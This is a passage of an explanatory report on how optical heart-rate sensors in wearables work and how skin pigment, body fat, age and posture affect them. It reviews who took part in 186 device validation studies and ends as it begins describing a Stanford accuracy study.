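# Who is in the study: age, sex, race and skin type in the cohorts behind consumer heart-rate and health algorithms

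## How light measures the pulse, and why it matters who is tested

Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse from changes in the light that skin returns as blood volume rises and falls with each heartbeat. Smartwatches, fitness bands and smart rings use it to estimate heart rate, and so do pulse oximeters, the clips that hospitals put on a patient's finger. A phone can do the same with its camera, from a fingertip over the lens or from video of the face (remote PPG). The sensor in each device records only changes in light. Software converts that record into beats per minute (bpm), and engineers develop and check the software on groups of volunteers.

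Who is tested matters because the light has to pass through skin, fat and blood vessels, which differ between people. For any group of users, such as older people, women or people with dark skin, there are three separate questions: whether the study included them, whether the device works worse for them, and whether the first explains the second. A device can be accurate for a group that was absent from the study, and inaccurate for one that was well represented if the problem is optical. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the measurement works and fails.

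### From light to heart rate

A typical watch holds green light-emitting diodes (LEDs) and light detectors against the wrist. Blood is red because it reflects red light and absorbs green, as Apple explains on its watch support page. When the heart beats, more blood fills the vessels under the sensor and absorbs more of the green light, so slightly less returns to the detector than between beats. The LEDs flash hundreds of times a second, and the readings trace a wave with one dip for each heartbeat.

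Green light is a compromise because it reaches usable vessels without going far past them. According to Collins and Woolley, in *Some heart-rate monitors give less reliable readings for people of colour*, blue light reaches only the tiniest vessels at the surface, where the pulse is weakest. Red and infrared light travel much deeper, but they also reflect off muscles and tendons, which move, and they suffer more interference from outside light. In a technical paper on its heart-rate sensing, Apple (2024) describes using infrared for background readings while the wearer is still and green during workouts. According to the same paper, arteries hold only about 30% of the blood in wrist tissue. The rest is in veins, has no pulse, and shifts when the arm moves.

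Most of the returning light therefore carries no information about the heart. Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG*, write the signal as

PPG(t) = DC + AC(t)

The terms come from electrical engineering. DC is the large steady part, which depends on skin, bone, muscle and venous blood. AC(t) is the small part that varies with each pulse of arterial blood. *Determinants of photoplethysmography signal quality at the wrist* (Charlton, Marozas and colleagues, 2025) analysed green-light recordings from 1,142 people and found that the pulsing part was typically 0.1% to 0.8% of the steady part. If the detector registers 100,000 units of light, the heartbeat changes that figure by about 100 to 800 units.

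To find the pulse, the software first filters out changes too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat. Charlton and colleagues, for example, kept rhythms between 0.5 and 12 cycles a second when they measured signal quality; the lower limit is 30 bpm. The software can then look for the strongest remaining rhythm (a peak at 1.2 cycles a second is 72 bpm) or pick out individual beats and time the gaps between them.

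Movement is the main obstacle because its rhythm can resemble the pulse. A runner's feet may strike the ground 170 times a minute, which is also a plausible heart rate for someone running hard. The algorithm uses data from the watch's accelerometer, a motion sensor, to suppress the part of the light signal that matches the arm's movement. Apple reports that steady movements, such as running and cycling, are easier to filter out than irregular ones, such as those in tennis or boxing. During a workout, Apple's software attempts a reading every five seconds and withholds it if motion has corrupted the signal too badly.

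Engineers express the clarity of the pulse as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log10(power at the pulse rhythm / power of the noise)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the pulse has ten times the power of the noise, and at 20 dB it has a hundred times. Most of the wrist recordings that Charlton and colleagues analysed fell between those two values.

### What melanin does to the light

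Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, lies in the epidermis, the outermost layer, above the blood vessels. It absorbs green light strongly and red light much less. The Beer-Lambert law gives the amount of light that survives a trip through an absorbing layer:

I = I₀ × e^(−μd)

Here I₀ is the light that enters, d is the thickness of the layer and μ is its absorption coefficient, which rises with the amount of pigment. Light from a watch has to cross the epidermis on the way in and again on the way out, so the exponent doubles. The light at the detector is then

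I(t) = I₀ × e^(−2μd) × R(t)

where R(t) is the fraction that the tissue underneath sends back, with its own steady part and pulsing part. Collins and Woolley cite measurements in which darker skin transmitted less than half as much green light as lighter skin. If each crossing lets through half as much, the round trip returns a quarter.

An artificial finger allows a more exact calculation and shows the limits of the law. For *Evaluation of skin pigmentation effect on photoplethysmography signals*, Osorio-Sanchez, May and Kyriacou (2025) built a silicone finger, pumped imitation blood through it at 60 pulses a minute, and covered it in turn with pale, medium and dark "skins" half a millimetre thick. At a green wavelength, the skins' absorption coefficients were 0.183, 0.248 and 0.290 per millimetre. Light crosses the skin twice, travelling one millimetre in total, so the law predicts that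 83%, 78% and 75% of it should get through, only a tenth less for the dark skin than for the pale one. In the experiment, the green pulse was visible under the pale skin but lost in noise under the other two. Even in red light, the height of the pulse fell from 1.07 volts under the pale skin to 0.10 volts under the dark one.

Part of the discrepancy comes from scattering. The simple law assumes that light travels straight through, but light zigzags in skin, and the longer path gives the pigment more chances to absorb it. The artificial finger also exaggerates the loss of green light, as its makers acknowledge. Its vessel lay about 2.5 mm down, deeper than the small vessels that green light reaches in a living finger, and its imitation blood lacked haemoglobin's strong absorption of green. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size on a real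 wrist.

In the formula, melanin multiplies the steady part and the pulsing part of R(t) by the same factor. This makes the wave shallower but does not change the spacing of its dips, so a heart beating 70 times a minute still produces 70 dips. The pulse becomes harder to measure because of noise that does not shrink with it, such as electrical noise in the detector and stray light from the room. Some light also bounces off the surface of the skin without reaching blood. *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (2025), which concerns phone cameras, notes that darker skin does not reduce these surface reflections, so the pulse becomes a smaller share of what the camera receives.

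A device can compensate by shining more light. Apple's watch automatically adjusts its LED current, detector sensitivity and sampling rate. Charlton and colleagues estimated how much such adjustments help by using the steady part of the signal as a stand-in for LED brightness. They classed skin by Fitzpatrick type, from I (palest) to VI (darkest). With brightness held constant in the statistical model, SNR fell by 0.5 dB for each step towards darker skin among people lying down, a drop that chance could explain. It fell by 0.8 dB a step among other volunteers recorded in several postures, a drop that was barely statistically significant. When brightness could vary as it does in use, the fall disappeared in both sets of recordings, and SNR rose with darker skin among the people lying down.

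This is reasonable evidence that brighter light offsets much of the loss, though it also drains the battery faster and produces more heat. The evidence is weaker for very dark skin, because only 784 of the 1,142 participants had a recorded skin type, and of those, 27 were type V and six were type VI.

### Lost readings and large errors

A faint pulse can make a watch show the wrong heart rate or none at all. Suppose the runner's heart is beating 140 times a minute. As long as the pulse is the strongest rhythm left after filtering, the watch shows about 140, whatever the runner's skin colour. If the pulse becomes weaker than the rhythm of the footfalls, the display may jump to 170 and stay there until the pulse is clear again, or the algorithm may detect that the signal is poor and show nothing. No fixed correction for dark skin could repair these errors, because they don't shift every reading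 by a constant amount. (Blood-oxygen readings are different because they depend on the ratio between two colours of light, which pigment can shift.) Apple's support page mentions both failures, saying that readings are occasionally abnormally high or low and that the watch may get no reading at all for a small percentage of users.

Many devices attach a confidence score to each reading, and software can discard readings with low scores, a practice known as confidence gating. This replaces some wrong readings with gaps, and it may not help everyone equally. Ray, Liaqat and colleagues (2021), in *Skin tone, Confidence, and Data Quality of Heart Rate Sensing*, tested seven smartwatches released between 2014 and 2019 on 18 people, who sat still with their hands on a table. The average error differed little with skin type. But on four of the seven watches, the number of readings with the top confidence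 score was lower by almost half or more for skin type VI. The scores understated the accuracy of many readings for type VI. Among readings from those four watches that fell within 2 bpm of a chest strap, most had the top score for types I to V, while most had only the middle score for type VI.

An app that kept only top-scoring readings would therefore have thrown away good data from the people with the darkest skin. The finding is based on only two people with type VI skin, because the pandemic stopped recruitment early, and two of the four watches produced usable data for only one of them. It shows that a device can go wrong in this way, but not how often current devices do.

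The choice of light can also favour the people engineers test it on. *Robust Prediction of Cardiorespiratory Signals from a Multimodal Physiological System* reports a test of an upper-arm device that combined several sensors. On light and medium skin, green light gave the smallest average error of any single sensor except the electrical one, but on dark skin it gave the largest. A team that tested only on light and medium skin would therefore have had good reason to choose green.

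### Age, sex, body fat and blood flow

Body size also changes the signal, possibly more than skin colour does. *Monte Carlo analysis of optical heart rate sensors in commercial wearables* (2021) reports computer simulations of three watches on wrists with Fitzpatrick skin types from I to VI and a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) from 20 to 45. A Monte Carlo simulation tracks many particles of light through a model of the tissue and randomly determines at each step whether a particle is scattered or absorbed. Higher BMI and darker skin reduced the signal by up to 61.2% in the Fitbit Versa 2, 32.9% in the Polar M600 and 32% in the Apple Watch Series 5.

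Most of that worst case comes from body fat. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated signal loss of up to 15% from skin type alone, between types I and VI, and of more than 60% between people of normal weight and people with severe obesity. Obesity thickens the dermis (the layer beneath the epidermis), reduces the density of its capillaries and leaves the arteries deeper. The spread between the three watches means that sensor layout can halve the loss for the same body. However, these simulations model only the light and leave out the software, and a 30% loss of signal may add no error in bpm if the pulse is still clearly distinguishable from the noise.

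Arteries stiffen with age, which dampens the pulse in the skin. Yet Charlton and colleagues found that SNR rose by about 1.2 dB per decade of age. They suspect this is because older people's recordings look more regular, since their heartbeat varies less from one beat to the next and their pulse wave has a simpler shape. They think it has little to do with how faithfully the sensor captures blood flow. An irregular rhythm can give even a clean recording a low SNR. Irregular rhythms become more common with age, so a study of healthy young adults barely tests this problem.

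The same analysis found no difference in SNR between women and men, but men did slightly better on another measure, the similarity of each pulse wave to the person's average wave. Kostrna and colleagues suggest that differences in where women and men carry fat beneath the skin may alter the light's path.

Blood flow changes within one person from minute to minute. Cold narrows the vessels of the wrist, sometimes so much that a watch cannot detect a pulse. Posture also affects the signal. Among the volunteers whom Charlton and colleagues studied, the median SNR was 9.0 dB when they stood with the arm hanging down, 16.6 dB when they raised the sensor to heart height and 18.6 dB when they lay down. Those gains of 7.6 and 9.6 dB are roughly two to four times the loss of 2.5 to 4 dB that the models imply between skin types I and VI at fixed brightness. Resting signals are stronger than a watch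 needs, so a study of people seated at a table can miss a weakness that appears on the street.

### Three ways of recording skin colour

To find out whether a device works worse on dark skin, researchers have to record how dark each volunteer's skin is. They commonly use the Fitzpatrick skin type, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised to describe how skin burns and tans in the sun, from type I, which always burns, to type VI, which hardly ever does. Usually the volunteer answers a short questionnaire or a researcher judges the type. Burning and tanning are related to pigment but are not the same as skin colour. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) list further faults in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*. Clinicians have trouble telling neighbouring categories apart on rating scales of this kind, and the same rater may give different answers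 on different occasions. Measured pigment also varies widely within a single Fitzpatrick type, most of all in the darker types, where PPG studies most need precision.

Errors in classifying skin type tend to hide differences in accuracy between groups. If some people with medium skin are classified as "dark" and some people with dark skin are not, the device's average errors for the two categories move closer together, even though it is no more accurate for anyone.

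The Monk Skin Tone scale, developed by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The researcher or the volunteer picks the shade closest to the volunteer's skin. This records colour directly, without questions about sunburn, and ten shades allow finer distinctions than the Fitzpatrick scale's six types. But the match is still made by eye, so the lighting, the quality of the print or screen, and the person choosing can all affect the result. The steps between shades also need not represent equal differences in melanin. Bent, Enache and colleagues (2021) conceded in *Reply*, a response to critics of their study of watch accuracy, that visual scales are imperfect.

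The individual typology angle (ITA) replaces the eye with an instrument. A colorimeter shines a standard light on the skin and reports its colour as a set of coordinates, two of which enter the formula: L*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b*, which is higher for yellower colours and lower for bluer ones. Then

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

The last factor converts the angle to degrees. For skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15, the fraction is 15/15 = 1, whose arctangent gives an ITA of +45°. Darker skin with L* = 35 and the same b* gives −15/15 = −1 and an ITA of −45°. Mulholland and colleagues classed skin with an ITA below 10° as dark. They cite a very close relationship between ITA and the total melanin in the epidermis (R² = 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

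ITA also has weaknesses. A colorimeter can cost more than $20,000, which is too expensive for many studies. The angle depends on yellowness as well as lightness. If b* in the second example were 10 instead of 15, ITA would drop from −45° to about −56° with no change in L*. Each measurement also describes only one patch of skin. In Mulholland and colleagues' cohort, the average ITA was 31.4° on the inner upper arm and 11.9° where the devices sat, on the wrist and outer arm. Measuring only the inner upper arm would have classed many volunteers as lighter than their skin was under the devices.

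### Race as a stand-in for pigment

Many studies record race or ethnicity but don't measure skin colour. Race is a social category, and people of one race can have very different amounts of melanin. All 58 participants in the study by Kostrna and colleagues identified as Hispanic, yet 30 had Fitzpatrick type III skin, 24 had type IV and four had type V. The study recruited only people with those three types, so skin colour varies even more among Hispanic people in general. In the study by Mulholland and colleagues, 13 of the 28 participants described themselves as people of colour, but only ten participants had an average ITA below 10° where the devices sat. At least three people of colour therefore did not meet the study's definition of dark skin. A comparison by race groups people whose skin absorbs quite different amounts of light, so it can miss an optical problem or misjudge its size.

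Race is still worth recording because it shows whom a study reached, which a colorimeter cannot show. A company that recruits mainly among its own staff or near its own offices may leave out whole communities without noticing. Race is also associated with differences in health, weight and access to medical care that are unrelated to melanin and may affect either the reading or the consequences of a wrong one. Kostrna and colleagues point out that underserved populations, in which darker skin and higher BMI are more common, also face a greater risk of heart disease. With data on both race and pigment, researchers can begin to separate the optical causes of a difference from the social ones.

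### Training cohorts, test cohorts and measures of error

Engineers build or calibrate a heart-rate algorithm using data from a group of volunteers called the training cohort. They measure the finished version's accuracy on a separate group, the test cohort, by comparing its readings with a reference measurement. The reference usually comes from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, or from a chest strap that works on the same principle.

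The training and test sets must contain different people. Potail and colleagues describe what happens when developers of blood-pressure algorithms cut long recordings into short windows and assign them at random to the two sets. Data from the same person can then appear in both, so the model can rely on patterns specific to that person, and its results look far better than they would for new people. Apple reports that it keeps test subjects separate from training subjects. Its newer background algorithm drew on data from more than 1,000 people, and the company gives results for 480 people whose data were not used in training.

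The makeup of the training cohort affects what the algorithm can learn, though including few members of a group does not by itself prove that the algorithm works badly for them. Omitting a group from the test cohort leaves the device's accuracy for that group unknown, but does not reduce it.

Researchers most often report accuracy as the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the difference between device and reference:

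MAE = (|difference 1| + |difference 2| + … + |difference n|) / n

The vertical bars mean the sign is ignored, so a reading 4 bpm too high and another 4 bpm too low give an MAE of 4, not 0. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) expresses each difference as a percentage of the reference value before averaging. An error of 6 bpm is 10% at a heart rate of 60 and 4% at 150, so a device can have a larger MAE but a smaller MAPE during exercise than at rest.

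Averages of this kind don't show the pattern of errors described above. A watch that always reads 1.5 bpm too high has an MAE of 1.5 bpm, and so does a watch that is exactly right in 19 readings out of 20 and wrong by 30 bpm in the other. The constant offset would hardly bother a runner, but the sudden 30 bpm error could trigger a false alarm.

MAE also covers only the measurements that produce a reading. The success rate is the share of attempted measurements that do. If a watch attempts 100 measurements on each of two people and returns 95 readings for one and 50 for the other, with an MAE of 3 bpm for both, the error alone does not show that the watch works less well for the second person. Apple publishes a closely related figure, which it calls availability, alongside accuracy. In everyday conditions, including walking outdoors, 87% of readings were within 5 bpm of a chest strap, and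 readings were available 91% of the time. Apple says its algorithms put accuracy ahead of availability, which is a defensible choice for a health device. But this makes a weak signal more likely to cause a missing reading than an inaccurate one, so a study that reports only error may find no difference between groups where one exists.

### How an average hides a group

The make-up of the test cohort changes the headline figure even when nothing about the device changes. Suppose that a watch has an MAE of 3 bpm for most people and 9 bpm for one group, and that everybody contributes the same number of readings. If the group makes up a fraction p of the cohort, the pooled average is

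3 × (1 − p) + 9 × p = 3 + 6p

| Worse-served group's share of the cohort | MAE for everybody else | MAE for the group | Pooled MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 bpm | 9 bpm | 3.3 bpm |
| 30% | 3 bpm | 9 bpm | 4.8 bpm |
| 50% | 3 bpm | 9 bpm | 6.0 bpm |

The subgroup gap, the difference in error between the two groups of users, is 6 bpm in every row. A manufacturer that tested on the 5% cohort could truthfully report an error of 3.3 bpm, while a competitor that recruited more widely would report a higher error for an identical watch. Missing readings can lower the average error further. If the higher-error group makes up 30% of the cohort but half of its readings fail, it contributes only about 18% of the data, and the pooled MAE falls from 4.8 to about 4.1 bpm.

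A diverse cohort is therefore of limited use until somebody reports its results by group. Apple (2026) announced that its latest watches had the highest heart-rate accuracy among leading wearables in a study of more than 1,000 people "with representation across demographic groups". A buyer can learn from such a ranking how the watch did overall, but not how it did for a 70-year-old woman or a man with type VI skin. In its 2024 paper, Apple says that its studies recruited people of varied sex, BMI, race, ethnicity and skin tone, but the table for the workout algorithm breaks down the results only by activity.

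Separate figures also require enough people in each group. The uncertainty of a group's average shrinks with the square root of the group's size. If individual errors typically differ from the group's average by 6 bpm, that average has a standard error of 3 bpm with four volunteers and 0.6 bpm with 100. With four people, even a gap as large as the 6 bpm in the example could be hard to distinguish from chance. The cohort of Kostrna and colleagues included four people with type V skin.

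## Who took part in 186 validation studies of consumer wearables

Universities and hospitals run many validation studies, which test the accuracy of consumer watches and bands, partly because manufacturers often publish no accuracy figures. *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies* (Schipper, 2026) reviewed 186 of these studies, with 8,786 participants in total, and estimated how many participants were women, older, overweight or dark-skinned. The review does not pool the studies' error figures, so it cannot show whether any watch works worse for a group that few researchers recruited. It also covers only the cohorts used to test devices, not those used to train their algorithms.

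Schipper's team searched the medical and engineering databases PubMed, Scopus and IEEE Xplore in June 2024 and again in July 2025. They kept English-language papers that compared a PPG measurement from a consumer device meant for all-day wear with a reference measurement. They excluded chest straps, which often serve as the reference, and studies of a single person. The search returned 1,403 records, about half of them duplicates. Of the 186 studies that remained, 160 tested heart rate and 25 tested blood oxygen, while smaller numbers tested heart rate variability, blood pressure or breathing rate. The studies covered 129 models from 33 brands, nearly all worn on the wrist.

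Most of the studies were small, with a median of 30 participants and the middle half between 19 and 49. *Validity of resting heart rate derived from contact-based smartphone photoplethysmography*, a review of pulse measurement by phone, cites a recommended sample of 45 for researchers who have not specified in advance how closely device and reference must agree. More than half of the 186 studies had fewer than 45 participants in total, even before they were divided into groups.

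### What researchers recorded about their volunteers

| Characteristic | Studies reporting it | Share of the 186 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 179 | 96% |
| Age | 178 | 96% |
| BMI | 101 | 54% |
| Fitzpatrick skin type | 35 | 19% |
| All of these, plus height and weight | 15 | 8% |

About four in five studies, then, do not report their participants' Fitzpatrick skin types. In a related field, *Quality Evaluation of Free-living Validation Studies* reviewed 222 studies that tested activity-tracking wearables in daily life and found that only 14% reported ethnicity.

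The share of studies that reported skin type rose from 1 of 24 (4%) in 2019 to 5 of 13 (38%) in 2025. The size of the rise is uncertain, because the 2025 figure covers only about half a year and would have been 23% if two fewer studies had reported skin type. Among the studies with usable data, Schipper found no clear trend over the years in any skin type's share of participants.

### Estimating group shares from averages

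Researchers seldom publish how many of their volunteers were over 65 or had obesity. They usually give a mean and a standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. Schipper's team estimated the group shares from those two numbers by assuming that ages, BMIs and skin types follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. They first expressed the boundary of each group as a distance from the mean:

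z = (boundary − mean) / SD

They then looked up how much of a normal curve lies beyond that distance. For example, if a study of 30 people reports a mean BMI of 24 and an SD of 3.5, the obesity boundary of 30 gives z = (30 − 24) / 3.5 = 1.71. About 4.3% of the curve lies above that point, which comes to 1.3 people. When the result was less than one person, they set the share to 0%. For studies of adults, they usually cut off the age curve at 18.

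The method comes from *Underrepresentation of Elderly People in Randomised Controlled Trials* (2012), in which Konrat, Boutron and colleagues used it to estimate the share of people aged 65 or over in 155 drug trials. They cautioned that ages in some trials might not follow a normal distribution. Assuming a normal distribution is riskier for watch studies, which may consist of 30 people, most of them students, with a few older volunteers. Half of the drug trials had more than 328 patients, and the drugs were for conditions common in later life, so 65 was less likely to fall at the far end of the age distribution.

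In such a group, the method can underestimate or overestimate the share of people over 65. If 28 volunteers are aged 25 and two are aged 70, the mean is 28 and the SD is about 11.4, so 65 is more than three SDs above the mean. The bell curve predicts about 0.02 people over 65, and the estimate rounds to 0% when the true share is 6.7%. If 30 volunteers have ages spread evenly from 20 to 64, the curve puts about 4% of them, or one person, over 65, although nobody is that old.

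Schipper expects overestimates to be more common, which would make the true shares of older people, people with obesity and people with dark skin even lower than the review's figures. This does not hold in every case, as the two 70-year-olds show. A median of 0% is best read as "very few or none".

### Older people and people with obesity

Some of the studies admitted only younger adults. Among the 112 that did not exclude older people and gave usable figures, the median share of participants aged 65 or over was 0%, and three quarters of the studies had 8% or less. But across the 149 studies with usable ages, Schipper's team estimated that 1,290 of the 6,367 participants, or 20%, were older people.

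Both figures can be right because every study has equal weight in the median, whatever its size, while larger studies contribute more to the total. If three studies each had 30 young volunteers and a fourth had 100 patients, 40 of them over 65, the median share of people over 65 would be 0%, but their share of all 190 participants would be 21%. The studies in the review follow much the same pattern. The 49 studies of patients had 4,921 participants, an average of about 100 each, while the other 137 studies averaged 28.

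Of the 1,290 older people, 1,247 (97%) took part in studies of patients. All the other studies with usable ages, from a decade of research, included only about 43, so healthy older people, who also buy watches, are nearly absent.

Patients are a poor substitute for healthy older people. Cardiovascular disease was the most common condition, studied in 21 of the 49 patient studies, and an irregular heartbeat can make a watch less accurate at any age. Four other studies tested surgical patients. Poor results in such groups may be due to illness rather than age, and good results from people in hospital beds are little evidence of how well a watch works on a healthy 70-year-old walking uphill.

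The pattern is similar but weaker for obesity. In 89 studies with usable BMI data, 473 of 3,428 people (14%) had a BMI of 30 or more, but the median share per study was 0%. Of those 473 people, 364 (77%) were in studies of patients and 109 were in other studies. The share of all participants with a BMI of 30 or more rose from 4% in 2016 to 22% in 2022, then fell to 15% in 2023 and 2024. The shortage of data on people with obesity matters because severe obesity weakened the light signal more than dark skin did in the simulations described earlier.

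The BMI figures also show roughly how much the rounding to zero removes. The estimated numbers of people with underweight, normal weight, overweight and obesity add up to 3,348, which is 80 (2%) short of the 3,428 participants, presumably because the team rounded away fractions of a person. Even if all 80 had obesity, the share with obesity would rise only from 14% to 16%.

### Women and men

The sexes were much better balanced. Across 179 studies, women made up 43% of the participants in the average study. In 102 of the studies, neither sex fell below 40%. Men were a clear majority in 46 and women in 17, while another 11 had only men and three had only women. Most researchers did not explain how they determined sex, so some of the figures may refer to gender.

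### Skin type

There is far less evidence on skin type. Of the 35 studies that reported it, some gave only the range or grouped several types together. Schipper's team could use data from only 19 studies, with 876 participants, a tenth of the people in the review. In those studies, the median share of participants was 33% for type II and 0% for both type V and type VI. Three quarters of the studies had 9% or less of type V, and three quarters had 1% or less of type VI.

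Some of these shares are also estimated from a mean and an SD, which works even less well for skin type than for age, because a bell curve treats the six Fitzpatrick types as points on a continuous line. The 19 studies may not resemble the rest, and the review has no data to check whether they do. Researchers who publish skin types may also be the ones who try to recruit a range of them, in which case the other studies had even fewer people with dark skin.

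Geography probably explains part of the result. The United States accounts for 54 of the 186 studies, Italy for 13, Germany for 12 and Australia for 11. India has one, and no African country appears in the list of study locations. The restriction to English may have made the imbalance worse. Schipper's team excluded only three papers because of their language, which they take as a sign that their search was poor at finding non-English papers rather than that few exist. They suggest that future reviews also search local scientific databases.

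### People who belong to more than one group

Old age, obesity and dark skin may each affect the signal, and one person can have all three. Schipper's team wanted to count people with such combinations but could not, because the studies published averages for only one characteristic at a time. If six of a study's 30 volunteers are over 65 and six have type V or VI skin, the number in both groups could be anywhere from zero to six.

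Two sexes, two adult age groups, four BMI groups and six skin types make 96 combinations, so a study of 30 people has nobody in at least 66 of them. Recruiting evenly on one characteristic still leaves gaps. *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*, a study at Duke University, spread its 53 participants equally across the Fitzpatrick types, but the oldest was 54, so it included no dark-skinned people over 65.

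Schipper describes an older person with obesity and dark skin as a possible "intersectional stress test" that current algorithms often fail. This is plausible because several small losses of signal could add up to a large one, but a count of participants provides no evidence for it. To test the idea, researchers would need to deliberately recruit people with each combination of traits and publish each group's results separately.

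### Why the groups are missing

Thirty-one of the 186 studies (17%) admitted only younger adults. Schipper's team think this was probably for safety, because many heart-rate studies include vigorous exercise, which can be dangerous for some people. Eighty-one studies excluded people with cardiovascular disease, and 46 excluded people with injuries, diseases or disabilities of the muscles and joints. Both kinds of condition become more common with age, so these rules can also exclude older people.

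Explicit age limits cannot fully explain the lack of older participants, because the median share of older people was 0% even in the studies without such limits. No study had a rule about skin colour, so eligibility rules don't explain why hardly anyone with type VI skin took part. Only eight studies set limits on BMI, and five of those excluded people with overweight or obesity.

Recruitment is a more likely cause. Of the 91 studies that gave a recruitment location, 46 recruited in hospitals, 26 exclusively at a university or within a research group, and only nine from local communities and associations. This closely fits the age figures, since hospitals supply older people who are ill and universities supply healthy young people. University recruitment is also common outside heart-rate research. In *Recommendations for Determining the Validity of Consumer Wearables and Smartphones*, which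 concerns estimates of energy use, 27 of 62 studies (44%) had recruited from a university community, and another 13 did not report where their participants came from.

Convenient recruitment can produce a cohort very different from the intended users. In *Laboratory comparison of consumer-grade and research-established wearables*, a study outside the review's 186, Mendt, Zout and colleagues (2025) examined whether cheap wearables could monitor heat stress among farmers in sub-Saharan Africa. They tested 22 medical students in Berlin, with a mean age of 24 and a mean BMI of 22.6, on a treadmill at stages chosen to match the effort of farm work, such as digging with a shovel. At the fastest stage analysed, the watch read 11.7 bpm lower on average than an electrocardiogram. This is a reason for caution about the watch's readings during hard effort, but the error could be larger or smaller for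 the farmers.

The US National Academies' *Improving Representation in Clinical Trials and Research* (2022) brings together evidence from medical research on barriers other than eligibility rules. Unwillingness is a weak explanation. A review of 20 studies with more than 70,000 people found that Black and Latino people agreed to take part at the same rates as white people. In a survey covering five southern US states and Puerto Rico, 75% of Black and Latino residents were willing to join a study, but more than 90% had never been asked. Distance matters because most research takes place at or near large academic centres. The cost of unpaid time off work is also a barrier. Distrust has some effect, though several studies found that it did not predict participation.

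Researchers' attitudes may also matter. In a survey of 313 researchers at one large US university, 87% called diversity very or extremely important, but only 38% said it was a priority in their own research programmes.

Most of this evidence concerns American medical research, including drug trials that can last for years. Testing a watch on a treadmill may take an hour, so lost wages should deter fewer people. But researchers can just as easily fail to invite people to a short study, and an advertisement on a student noticeboard reaches only the people who pass it. Nobody has measured how much each barrier contributes in watch studies.

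### Equal groups or population shares

Schipper judged under-representation against equal shares, with each of the four BMI groups expected to make up about 25% of the participants. The obvious alternative is to compare each group with its share of the population. People with underweight (a BMI below 18.5) are under-represented by the first benchmark but not by the second.

In the median study, an estimated 3% of participants had underweight. According to Ansai, Fryar and Afful (2026), in *Prevalence of Underweight Among Children, Adolescents, and Adults*, the figure for American adults is 1.6%. Agboola, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Diversity of Clinical Trials Informing Health Technology Assessments*, offer a way to turn such figures into a verdict. They divided a group's share of a drug trial by its share of the relevant population and treated a ratio of at least 0.8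 as adequate. The same cut-off gives these results:

| Benchmark | Target share | Median share in the studies | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal BMI groups | 25% | 3% | 0.12 | Under-represented |
| Share of US adults | 1.6% | 3% | 1.9 | Adequate |

Equal groups are better for finding out whether a device works worse for some people. The uncertainty of a difference between two group averages depends mostly on the smaller group:

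standard error = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and s is the typical spread of individual errors. If s is 6 bpm and a study has 100 participants, two groups of 50 give a standard error of 1.2 bpm. Groups of 98 and 2, which roughly match the share of Americans who are underweight, give 4.3 bpm. A study whose groups match their shares of the population could therefore miss a large gap between them.

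Recruiting groups in proportion to their share of the population is better for predicting how a device will perform on average. If the watch in the earlier example has an error of 3 bpm for most people and 9 bpm for a group that makes up 2% of users, the average error across users is 3.1 bpm, but a study with two equal groups would report 6 bpm. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each group's result by its share of users (0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 9 ≈ 3.1). An equal design can therefore answer both questions if the researchers publish results for each group. Weighting cannot fix a proportional design that tested only two people from a small group.

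The estimate for underweight may be too high. Across all 89 studies with usable data, Schipper put the total share at 7%, more than four times the American figure. Even among Americans aged 20 to 39, Ansai and colleagues found only 2.5%. Some of the difference may be real, since the studies come from many countries and recruited many young people. But a bell curve with the review's overall mean BMI of 24.8 and SD of 4.2 puts 6.7% of people below 18.5, whether or not any underweight volunteers took part. BMI tends to have a longer tail on the heavy side, so a symmetrical curve overestimates the number of underweight people. The rating of "adequate" holds as long as the true share is at least 1.3%.

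Both benchmarks also depend on choices that have little to do with the device. An equal share for each of six skin types is about 17%, so types V and VI together would make up 33% of participants. If researchers combine those two types into one "dark" group, leaving five groups, the target for that group falls to 20%. Population shares depend on which population researchers choose. Managed Healthcare Executive's *ICER to shine a light on clinical trial diversity* describes a review of 110 publications on diversity in clinical research. About 85% defined a benchmark, but fewer than half used the make-up of the patients with the disease, and only 64% specified what would count as adequate.

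The participants in a watch study could be compared with the people who own the watch, the people a health service hopes to screen with it, or everyone in the countries where it is sold, because no single disease defines who a watch is for. A Finnish study with no volunteers of skin type VI might represent its own city well but still be of little help to a buyer in Lagos.

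## Stanford and Duke: two small studies that disagree

Teams at Stanford and Duke directly tested whether wearables are less accurate on dark skin, using devices released between 2014 and 2018. In 2017 the Stanford team linked darker skin to larger heart-rate errors. In 2020 the Duke team found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between skin types. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because neither study had enough people with dark skin to settle the question. As product tests, both studies are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still useful examples of what a small cohort can and cannot show.

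### Stanford: sixty people and seven devices

Shcherbina, Mattsson and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy in Wrist-Worn, Sensor-Based Measurements of Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure*, tested seven devices: the Apple Watch, Samsung Gear S2, Fitbit Surge, Basis Peak, Mio Alpha 2, Microsoft Band and PulseOn. They advertised at Stanford University and in local amateur sports clubs, then chose volunteers who varied in age, height, weight, BMI, wrist size and fitness. The 29 men and 31 women were aged 21 to 64. None of the women had obesity. The team tested the devices in two batches, each on 40 people, so only 20 of the 60 volunteers wore all seven.

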